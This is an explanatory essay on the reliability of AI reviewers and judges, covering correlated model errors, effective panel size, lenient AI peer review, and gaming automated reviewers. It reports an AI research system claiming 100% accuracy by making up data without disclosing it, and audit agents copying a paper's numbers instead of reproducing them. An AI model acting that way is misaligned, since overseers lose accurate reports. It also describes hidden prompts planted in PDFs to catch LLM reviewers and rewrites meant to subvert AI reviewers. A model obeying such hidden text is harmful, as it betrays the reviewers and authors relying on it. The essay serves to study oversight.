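Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this bias in verdicts on written answers. Their 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judges, without an answer key, decided whether each free-text answer was correct. The multiple-choice versions supplied the models' true accuracy and a measure of similarity:

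similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The score corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap more.

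All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

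Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, a model trained on another model's answers also improved more when the two were less similar. If the judge in a training pipeline resembles the model in training, it may therefore overlook more mistakes, and the model may learn less from it.

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and they did not establish its cause.

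Despite this convergence, better models can produce less false agreement. Suppose the false acceptance rates in the earlier example halve, to 5% and 2.5%, while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. False agreement falls from 2.5% to 1.8%, but the second reviewer now catches only 27% of the better reviewer's false acceptances, down from 51%.

### Choosing a reviewer from another company

An obvious response is to use a reviewer from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from five families. The models judged true and false claims from five datasets, giving 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. The researchers got each model's verdicts using two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

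| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

For both probes, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed false agreement. With the logistic probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families. One reason is that two families contained only one model each, and both were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left out these two models, the logistic figures were equal at 8.4%, while the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% and 8.9%.

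Under the formula, the benefit is so small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement in this study, and changing families removes only part of that correlation. But individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a pipeline could gain far more by measuring particular pairs than by picking two models from different families.

In the earlier example, where the two reviewers had false acceptance rates of 10% and 5%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving either reviewer's error rate instead would lower it to about 2.0%. Accuracy also explains why reading the models' internal activity worked better than reading their answers. The mass-mean probe reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, although its errors were at least as correlated.

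These results come from pairs of models that judged the same fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues did not test one model reviewing another's work, and they think errors may correlate more in that setting.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Adding more reviewers runs into the same problem. The average of *n* independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance is σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

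effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.44, nine reviewers count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent reviewers. Five count as 1.8, and an unlimited number as only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine LLMs from seven developers. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between their errors for all 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.391, which the formula converts to 2.18 effective votes. The correlation of 0.44 comes from a separate test, RewardBench, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

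| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

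The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, which isn't quite true, but a method without that assumption gave an effective number of 2.16 on the main task. The effective number measures how much averaging steadies the result, not how often the result is right. In accuracy, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every task. But a pipeline can't simply use that model, because identifying it requires an answer key.

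Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If several models share a reasonable minority reading, their errors will look correlated. This can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers.

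Panels of people did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing answers from the pooled annotations, so the estimate doesn't account for the habits of individual annotators.

None of the obvious fixes worked well. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Giving more accurate models more weight, or combining the votes with an established statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. These models are no longer the leading ones, and newer models may have different correlations.

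A panel can help more if it pools its members' findings instead of voting. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together found 83.3% of the inserted errors, more than the best model found alone. If the models had missed errors independently, they would have found at least 96% together, even if the other five had all been as weak as the worst. The shortfall may not reflect a shared blind spot, because some of the inserted errors may not have been real errors. Pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms.

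### How alike AI reviews are

Scientific reviews are harder to compare than multiple-choice answers, because two reviewers can describe the same problem differently. Kim and colleagues, whose 45 scientists rated reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, compared individual criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, about six times as often as two human reviewers (3.4%). An AI and a human overlapped much less than two AIs did. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI therefore only slightly reduced the variety of criticisms, and most of the repetition would come from adding a second AI.

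Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of whole reviews of 60 ICLR papers, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when AI wrote them and 0.811 when people did. Some of the difference comes from stock phrases. One AI model wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

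The AI reviewers' scores also had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The formula for effective votes needs the correlation between errors, so the 0.49 can't be used there, because scores also agree when both reviewers are right. Still, the low correlation with human scores suggests that the AI reviewers share standards or biases that human reviewers don't have.

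Running a model again does not add much variety either. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) collected 30 reports on each of 58 papers from each model. The reports were very similar within each model, and the similarity between ChatGPT's and Gemini's reports was 0.85 to 0.94. However, the design of the system can increase variety. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), models trained to write reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02 on a measure of diversity, the paper's own system of several cooperating agents scored 0.31, and human committees scored 0.43.

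Similarity scores between reviews reflect wording as well as content. *Twice-Told Critiques* largely avoids this by using an LLM to list the criticisms in each review and match those that describe the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews did not get shorter, but a third review added an average of 5.46 problems not found in the first two, down from 6.12.

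AI writing accounts for some of the rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written than when it flagged neither. Rewriting older human reviews with an LLM raised their overlap by less than one point, so a shared writing style, which might make criticisms easier to match, seems to explain little of this difference. Overlap also rose between reviews the detector did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those reviewers may have used AI without leaving traces in the text, or something else may have changed.

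More overlap is not always bad, since two perfect reviewers would list the same problems. It does harm when repeated comments replace ones that would have revealed something new. The falling number of new problems in the third review suggests this is happening at ICLR, but it does not show how many of the lost criticisms were correct or important.

### Many different examiners or one shared model

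Patent examiners have almost the opposite problem, because their grant rates vary widely. The rates over three years average 77%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, according to Patent Bots' *Patent Examiner Statistics*. Examiners one standard deviation below and above the average therefore grant 60% and 94% of applications, respectively. If each examiner decided 180 cases, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points.

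Part of this variation comes from the work rather than the examiner. Some technologies produce stronger applications than others, and senior examiners have less time per case. Righi and Simcoe (2017) found in *Patent Examiner Specialization* that examiners also specialize within their small groups, so even colleagues in the same group may not receive the same mix of applications. But large differences remain within fields, so an applicant's success depends partly on luck. IPWatchdog (2018) calculated a standard deviation of 10 points among examiners in digital and optical communications and 23 points in display systems.

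A single AI reviewer used across the whole office would remove most of that luck, but its mistakes would no longer vary from case to case. Suppose each unsound application has one of ten equally common kinds of flaw, and human examiners accept 30% of these applications on average. If examiners differ enough in which flaws they miss, every kind has some chance of being caught. A model that always misses three kinds and catches the other seven also accepts 30%, but it accepts every application with one of those three flaws.

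With many different reviewers, a submitter can resubmit an unsound item until one of them accepts it. Resubmitting it to the same model does not help if the model's verdict does not change. But once submitters learn which flaws the model misses, or that an easy rewrite raises its score, they can all exploit the same weakness. If every unsound application had one of those three flaws, the false acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 100% even if the model stayed the same.

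Once somebody finds a mistake in a shared model, it is easier to correct than mistakes scattered among thousands of examiners, because the office could search past decisions for the same flaw and fix the model for everyone. But when examiners decide similar applications differently, their disagreement may reveal that something is wrong. If one model decides every case, there is no such disagreement, so somebody has to look for its blind spots deliberately.

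Shared mistakes can also get sound submissions rejected. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure is not an error rate. But the simulation shows how an applicant whom one model undervalues may be rejected everywhere, and the same could happen to a sound paper if every journal relied on similar AI reviewers.

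### A different model, a better model or an outside check

A pipeline that already has one AI reviewer could add a different model, switch to a better one, or check the work against something outside the models. Song compared some of these options using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself, in fresh conversations, and three models from other companies, of which GPT-5.4 was the strongest.

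| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 both times | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 both times, excluding one piece of work with a failed review | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the same exclusion | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but the difference between it and two GPT-5.4 reviews was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4's single review in the mixed pair found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together. The gain over two Claude reviews could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at this task rather than from using two different models, and Song says the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

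The false agreement formula shows how much the reviewers' misses overlapped. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.31. Even though the reviewers came from different companies, their misses were far from independent, but some of this overlap would arise because certain errors were harder to find.

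The size of Claude's disadvantage is uncertain. The work was in Korean, and a program matched the reviews to a Korean list of errors. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors Claude found. The results also varied by type of work, with Claude scoring slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code and much lower on tutorials.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the reviewer's ability matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and produced a final version, which had to pass hidden tests.

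| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% passed | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% passed | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews of Codex's drafts raised the pass rate by 18 points, but Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts lowered it by almost 9. In both pairings the reviewer was a different model from the submitter, so using a different model can't by itself explain the results. Codex also improved its own drafts by 13 points, which shows that it can be useful for a model to review its own work. The results were best when the stronger model wrote the first draft.

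These reviewers could rewrite the work, which is riskier than only accepting or refusing it. Codex repaired 3 of Claude's programs that had failed and broke 13 that had passed. Running the tests before and after the review would have exposed all 13 mistakes. Few real projects have tests this complete, but the example shows the advantage of an outside check, whose result does not depend on whether the reviewer shares the writer's misunderstanding.

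Zietsman's experiments support the same conclusion. Executable specifications, which state what a program should do in a form that a computer can test, caught all the planted bugs, including the medical coding error that every model missed. Zietsman knew where the bugs were when preparing the specifications, which biases the comparison in their favour, and describes the results as directional. In practice, a specification would catch the medical coding error only if its writer knew the coding rule and thought to include it.

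An outside check also has to be able to detect the kind of fault involved. Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches mathematically for inputs that trigger a flaw, to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. Six standard security tools together found only 2 of the 90. The models that wrote the code identified 70 of the 89 flaws in the review test, which suggests that a model can recognize mistakes it made while writing. But every program in that test was vulnerable, so it did not measure false alarms, and a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%.

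For code, mathematics and data analysis, the evidence favours adding an outside check before adding a second model. Tests, proof checkers and repeated calculations can catch a mistake that every available model shares. However, they cover only what somebody has specified, and many judgements about a paper's argument or a patent's obviousness can't be checked this way. For those, a more accurate reviewer is usually safer than one that is merely different. Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by their accuracy and their shared errors, both measured on work like the pipeline's own.

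## Approval without checking

An accurate reviewer protects a pipeline only if it examines the work before approving it. A reviewer is rubber-stamping when it is almost as likely to approve unsound work as sound work. The test is to compare the share of sound submissions it accepts with the share of unsound ones it accepts. If the two shares are equal, unsound work is as common among accepted submissions as among all submissions, and users gain nothing from the review.

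Suppose 30% of submissions are unsound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 70% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it accepts 630 sound ones and 210 unsound ones, so 25% of the accepted work is unsound. Without review, 30% would be.

| | Sound work accepted | Unsound work accepted | Unsound rate divided by sound rate | Overall approval rate | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
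| No review | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 30% |
| Lenient reviewer | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 84% | 25% |
| Harsh but careless reviewer | 60% | 47% | 0.78 | 56% | 25% |
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 72% | 12.5% |

The harsh reviewer rejects almost half of all submissions, but the work it accepts is no better than the work the lenient reviewer accepts. This is because the acceptance rate for unsound work, divided by the rate for sound work, is the same for both reviewers. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is rubber-stamping, accepting unsound work as often as sound work, and a ratio of 0 means it accepts no unsound work.

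A high approval rate proves nothing by itself. If 2% of submissions are unsound, and a reviewer accepts 10% of those and 98% of the sound ones, the reviewer approves about 96% of all submissions, and only about 0.2% of the approved work is unsound.

Critics of the US patent office have often cited its approval rate. Some claimed that it eventually granted as many as 97% of applications, but later work refuted that figure, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Is the USPTO a "Rubber Stamp"?* (2007). Lemley and Sampat studied applications from January 2001 in *Is the Patent Office a Rubber Stamp?* (2008). Lemley's *Can the Patent Office Be Fixed?* (2015) summarizes their finding that roughly three quarters of applicants ultimately get at least one patent. Lemley and Sampat concluded that the office was not a rubber stamp, because it blocked a small but significant number of applications. But they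 acknowledge in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (2008) that they couldn't say whether the grant rate was too high without knowing how many applications deserved a patent.

The IPKat's *Examining US patent examinations* (2009) reports that 86% of these examinations began with an objection, and that 1,833 of the 9,960 applications became patents after a "final" rejection. Even these details don't show whether each of those 1,833 applicants narrowed an excessive claim until it was sound or wore the examiner down.

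Frakes and Wasserman's comparison of examiners before and after promotion comes closer to the test. If GS-7 examiners made no mistakes, GS-14 examiners would accept all the sound applications and between 22% and 40% of the unsound ones. That is a serious error rate, but it is far below the 100% that rubber-stamping would produce.

### Whether a broken argument changes the review

Researchers can also run the test by damaging a sound paper and checking whether the review changes. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with 133 papers that major AI and language-technology conferences had accepted. They had GPT-4o-mini map how each paper's results supported its conclusions and main findings, then break one of those links. It made three kinds of edit:

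- It overstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or by changing "outperforms text-only baselines" to "outperforms all existing models".
- It added a result to a conclusion that the experiments had not produced.
- It weakened or reversed a result, so that the conclusion no longer followed.

This produced 391 damaged versions. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, small language errors or a different layout.

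The reviewers were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models, Phi-4 and three specialized systems called TreeReviewer, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer. For each review, Dycke and Gurevych measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of comments that were positive, and the score. For every reviewer, the damaging edits had no statistically significant effect on these measures beyond that of the harmless edits.

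The experiment also included a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the damage and lowered its score, to check that the measures worked. The measures clearly detected that reviewer's reactions. However, it noticed every fault, so the measures might have missed the reactions of a reviewer that noticed only a few. Human annotators judged that about 90% of a sample of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, but often disagreed about individual edits. The experiment had no human reviewers for comparison, and people might have missed many of these changes too.

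Newer reviewers detect this kind of fault more often. The AAAI-26 system, for example, found two thirds of the errors inserted into papers' main arguments. But that system made no recommendations, and a reviewer that finds a fatal flaw can still list it among several minor ones, leave the score unchanged, and recommend acceptance.

### Leniency towards weak papers

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the AI-text detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. They estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them, after subtracting the share that GPTZero wrongly flagged in earlier years.

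When a paper had both AI-assisted and human reviews, the AI-assisted ones scored it 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. If another human reviewer had given the paper the lowest score, the gap was 0.45 points. Russo Latona and colleagues then paired papers that had similar topics and the same human scores, except that one paper in each pair had an AI-assisted review in place of a human one. That paper's chance of acceptance was 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher if it was near the borderline.

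*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. When it compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR, it found no clear sign that AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. The AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers 0.34 points more than human reviews did and gave other papers 0.24 points more, and the difference between these gaps could be chance. The gaps were 0.63 and 0.25 points when the comparison wasn't limited to reviews of the same paper.

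The more likely explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are generous to weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them, and AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones. For papers that another human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human reviews, while for good papers there was almost no gap. This leniency moves a pipeline towards rubber-stamping because it raises the acceptance rate for weak work and barely changes the rate for good work.

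Neither study shows that AI causes the leniency, because reviewers who use AI may already be less careful or less confident. Comparing reviews of the same paper does not rule this out. Leniency towards weak papers is also not the same as a high false acceptance rate, because a low-scoring paper may be sound but unimportant.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers without human involvement. On a sample from ICLR 2025, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers had rated it. A venue that accepted papers on those scores would come close to rubber-stamping. People who used AI still distinguished strong papers from weak ones to some extent.

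GPT-4o is now an old model, and the results depend heavily on which model judges. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites a study in which the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to the human originals ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the judge. It also cites a result in which LLM reviewers gave a set of AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

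In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which AI both wrote and reviewed papers. They turned eight award-winning papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) into research tasks and gave them to six automated research systems, most of which ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini. The systems produced 45 papers, but eight were too short to review. Three AI reviewers (DeepReviewer, SafeReviewer and ZGCA) assessed the other 37, and the automated process accepted 10.

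Human researchers then reviewed those 10 papers, knowing that AI had written them. They mostly rated the papers between borderline reject and reject, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The abstract of *MLReplicate* presents the 59% as a share of the acceptances, but its results section and *RECLAIM* both give it as a share of the human reviews. Each paper had three reviews, so at least six of the 10 papers must have received this complaint from at least one reviewer.

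The AI reviewers turned down 27 of the 37 papers, so they were not simply approving everything. But nobody asked the human reviewers to read those 27, so sound and unsound papers can't be compared. If none of the 37 papers deserved acceptance, the false acceptance rate was 27%.

One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, yet the AI reviewers accepted at least one of its papers. Human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of their reviews of its work. Two of the eight tasks came from position papers, which need no experiments, and this may partly explain these results. Apart from those cases, neither the human nor the AI reviewers reliably recognized from the text that no experiments had been run.

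### The person who signs off

Many pipelines rely on a person to approve what an AI reviewer recommends. How much this helps depends on how often the person checks. Suppose the AI would accept 70% of unsound work and a person working alone would accept 30%, while both accept 90% of sound work. If the person copies the AI's recommendation in 80% of cases and checks the rest independently, together they accept

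0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

of unsound work. When 30% of submissions are unsound, the defect rate is then 23%, close to the 25% that the AI would produce alone, although a person has approved every item.

ICLR's area chairs read a paper's reviews and recommend whether to accept it. Their decisions offer some evidence about how closely people follow AI. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI writing in up to 49% of the chairs' summaries for 2025. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, those with AI-assisted summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, which would turn a 50% chance into about 55%.

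However, the area chairs do not seem to have copied the AI's decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 19%, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%. Some chairs may have decided first and then asked an AI to write the explanation, perhaps more often when they were accepting a paper. The result also shows that a model's leniency depends on its task, since GPT-4o was lenient as a reviewer but strict when summarizing other people's reviews.

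In the ICLR 2025 trial of AI feedback, reviewers revised only 27% of the reports that received suggestions. They may defer more to an AI verdict, because copying a verdict saves work while acting on a suggestion adds it. Researchers could test this directly by showing a wrong AI recommendation to randomly chosen reviewers and comparing how often they approve an unsound paper with how often unassisted reviewers approve it.

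Some reviewers appear to leave the writing entirely to AI. Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Such figures depend on the detector and its settings. Wang and colleagues describe an audit of 969 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, in which a detector gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score when it examined whole documents, but made high-confidence detections in 12.7% when it examined 100-word passages. In another test, commercial detectors classified some human-written reviews as fully AI-generated when AI had only polished them. ICLR therefore used detectors only to select suspicious papers and reviews for senior committee members to check.

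Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't tell whether a reviewer had read the paper. A reviewer might study it closely and have an AI write up their notes, or read only the abstract and write three vague sentences without help. Reviewing without reading can also lead to unfounded rejections. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* reports that one group withdrew an ICLR 2026 paper after four rejections, saying the reviewers had complained of missing experiments that were in the paper.

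ICML 2026 tested for a specific behaviour instead of judging the style of the text. Some of its reviewers had agreed to use no AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the conference checked the first group:

1. The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and chose two at random for each paper.
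2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see it.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a match was very unlikely to be a coincidence.
4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was commenting on it.

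The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of the conference's reviews. The organizers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers for which those reviewers were responsible. The true number of violations was probably higher, because most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but not always, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could also avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the output.

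The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes a critic who called such prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Agarwal and colleagues do not present the method as a test of quality, and say they did not judge whether the flagged reviews were good. The method enforces an agreement about how people review, but it can't show whether reviewers who kept to it checked the papers.

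### Requiring evidence for an approval

A pipeline can make unchecked approval harder by requiring the reviewer to submit evidence of a check. In software, the evidence could be a test run on the exact version that the project will merge. For a scientific paper, it could be a number that the reviewer reproduced from the authors' data. For a patent, which an examiner must grant unless there is a stated ground for refusal, it could be a log of the searches, the closest documents found and the part of the claim that each document lacks.

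Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found that some of the systems' papers left out essential facts. In one experiment, they secretly gave 20% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method could be expected to score at most about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs. It had made its own data or used only part of the data provided, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

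Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of misconduct or error: choosing unsuitable tests, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and reporting only the best of many results. For each kind, they used 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the system's code and logs. The acceptance rates in this table are calculated from the study's figures for correct detections and false alarms.

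| The auditor sees | Flawed projects it clears | Sound projects it clears | Flawed rate divided by sound rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 53.0% | 55.7% | 0.95 | 51.4% |
| The paper, code and logs | 21.7% | 70.0% | 0.31 | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was almost as likely to clear a flawed project as a sound one. It nearly met the definition of a rubber stamp even though it objected to almost half the projects. With 30% of submissions flawed, 29% of the projects it cleared would have been flawed. The code and logs would have lowered that to about 12%. (Wang and colleagues' survey gives accuracies of 55% and 82% for this study, but the study itself reports 51.4% and 74.0%.)

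The conditions favoured the auditor. It was told which flaw to look for, and Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the flaws and changed the logs to match. A dishonest submitter could instead edit the logs to hide a flaw. But inspecting the underlying files has also exposed problems in human research. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, an AI reviewer read the code behind a claim of 1,000 random repetitions and found that the program ran only 68 fixed ones.

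### What the evidence costs and how it can mislead

Even with the code and logs, Luo and colleagues' auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Rejecting every flagged project would therefore turn away many honest submitters, so somebody has to investigate each alarm. Submitters also have to prepare and share their files, which is difficult when the data are confidential. Reproducing one number takes less work than repeating every experiment, but it leaves the rest of the paper unchecked.

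Even a simple search log would add a lot of work. If completing one added an hour to the average nineteen-hour patent examination, the US office would need about 470 more examiners to maintain its pace. If it kept the same staff and deadlines, examiners would have to take that hour from the search itself.

The evidence can also be wrong. In *ReproBridge* (2026), people checked 818 outcomes from attempts to reproduce results from eight papers. They judged 33 of 409 outcomes invalid when the attempt started from the authors' raw code, and 6 of 409 when it started from files prepared for reproduction. Good preparation by submitters could make the reviewer's evidence more trustworthy, although outcomes from the same paper are not independent.

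A failed reproduction may also be the reviewer's mistake. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that organizers of a project to reproduce ICML 2026 papers withdrew an accusation of error after finding that they had mixed up units of time in their comparison. In another study it cites, verdicts on the same work varied between audits. Authors therefore need a chance to respond before a failed reproduction counts against them.

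A required record becomes a formality when a reviewer can produce it without doing the check. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes a test in which AI agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper they were auditing when missing materials made reproduction impossible. Anyone who looked only for a matching number would have counted these as successes. A pipeline could prevent such copying by hiding the reported results from the agent, but agents in the same test were modestly more accurate overall when they had the paper.

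Other records are accurate, but the checks they describe don't test whether the claims are justified. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared an AI-written report's function names, settings, citations and reported numbers with the underlying files. The audit found no substantive mismatch, and the paper notes that this audit does not replace a separate audit of the claims. A report could pass all of these comparisons and still call a correlation a cause, as some of Dycke and Gurevych's damaged papers did.

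The required evidence should therefore concern the claim the decision depends on, and someone other than the reviewer should be able to repeat the check. A test run meets both conditions if it covers the feature the change is supposed to add. A patent search log is harder to judge because a second examiner can repeat the recorded searches, but neither examiner may have thought to look for the document that defeats the patent claim.

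## Submissions written to please an automated reviewer

Submitters can learn what an automated reviewer rewards and produce that instead of better work. This is easier with an AI reviewer than with a person, because an AI takes little time or money to consult and its answers are predictable.

Suppose trivial changes in wording shift an AI reviewer's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An author who writes ten versions of a paper and keeps the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about 0.8 points. At $0.25 for each rewrite and $1 for each review, this costs $12.50. The gain will carry over to the venue's official review if the reviewer always gives the same text the same score, but will probably disappear if the score varies at random each time. Authors can't practise on human reviewers like this, because a review can take months and the next one usually comes from someone else.

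Authors can learn to please a venue's automated reviewer without having access to it. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that AI models share some preferences, so what an author learns from one model can work on another.

### Honest revision and manipulation

An author can revise a paper honestly after an AI review by correcting an analysis, adding a missing experiment or explaining a step that confused the reviewer. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that could run new experiments as well as edit the text. Its papers scored higher after each round of review, and a separate AI reviewer also preferred the later versions. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the work itself improved. The new experiments make this plausible, but the second reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence, since both reviewers may favor the same style.

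Other revisions change the presentation but not the evidence. Wang and colleagues ask whether a change improves the work, makes it easier to assess, or only changes the verdict. A rewritten passage about a study's limitations could explain them better or just make them sound less important. Instructions to the AI reviewer that human readers can't see are easier to classify, because they contain no information about the work.

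### How much rewriting raises scores

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Baumann and colleagues tested how rewriting affects AI review scores, using 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers. Two LLMs rewrote each paper under four different sets of instructions, without any new experiments, and three AI reviewers scored the results. Across the 24 combinations of LLM, instructions and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered.

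Some of the rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support, which makes the higher scores more worrying. One of the four sets of instructions also asked the LLM to subvert the reviewer, so the average across all four does not isolate the effect of better prose.

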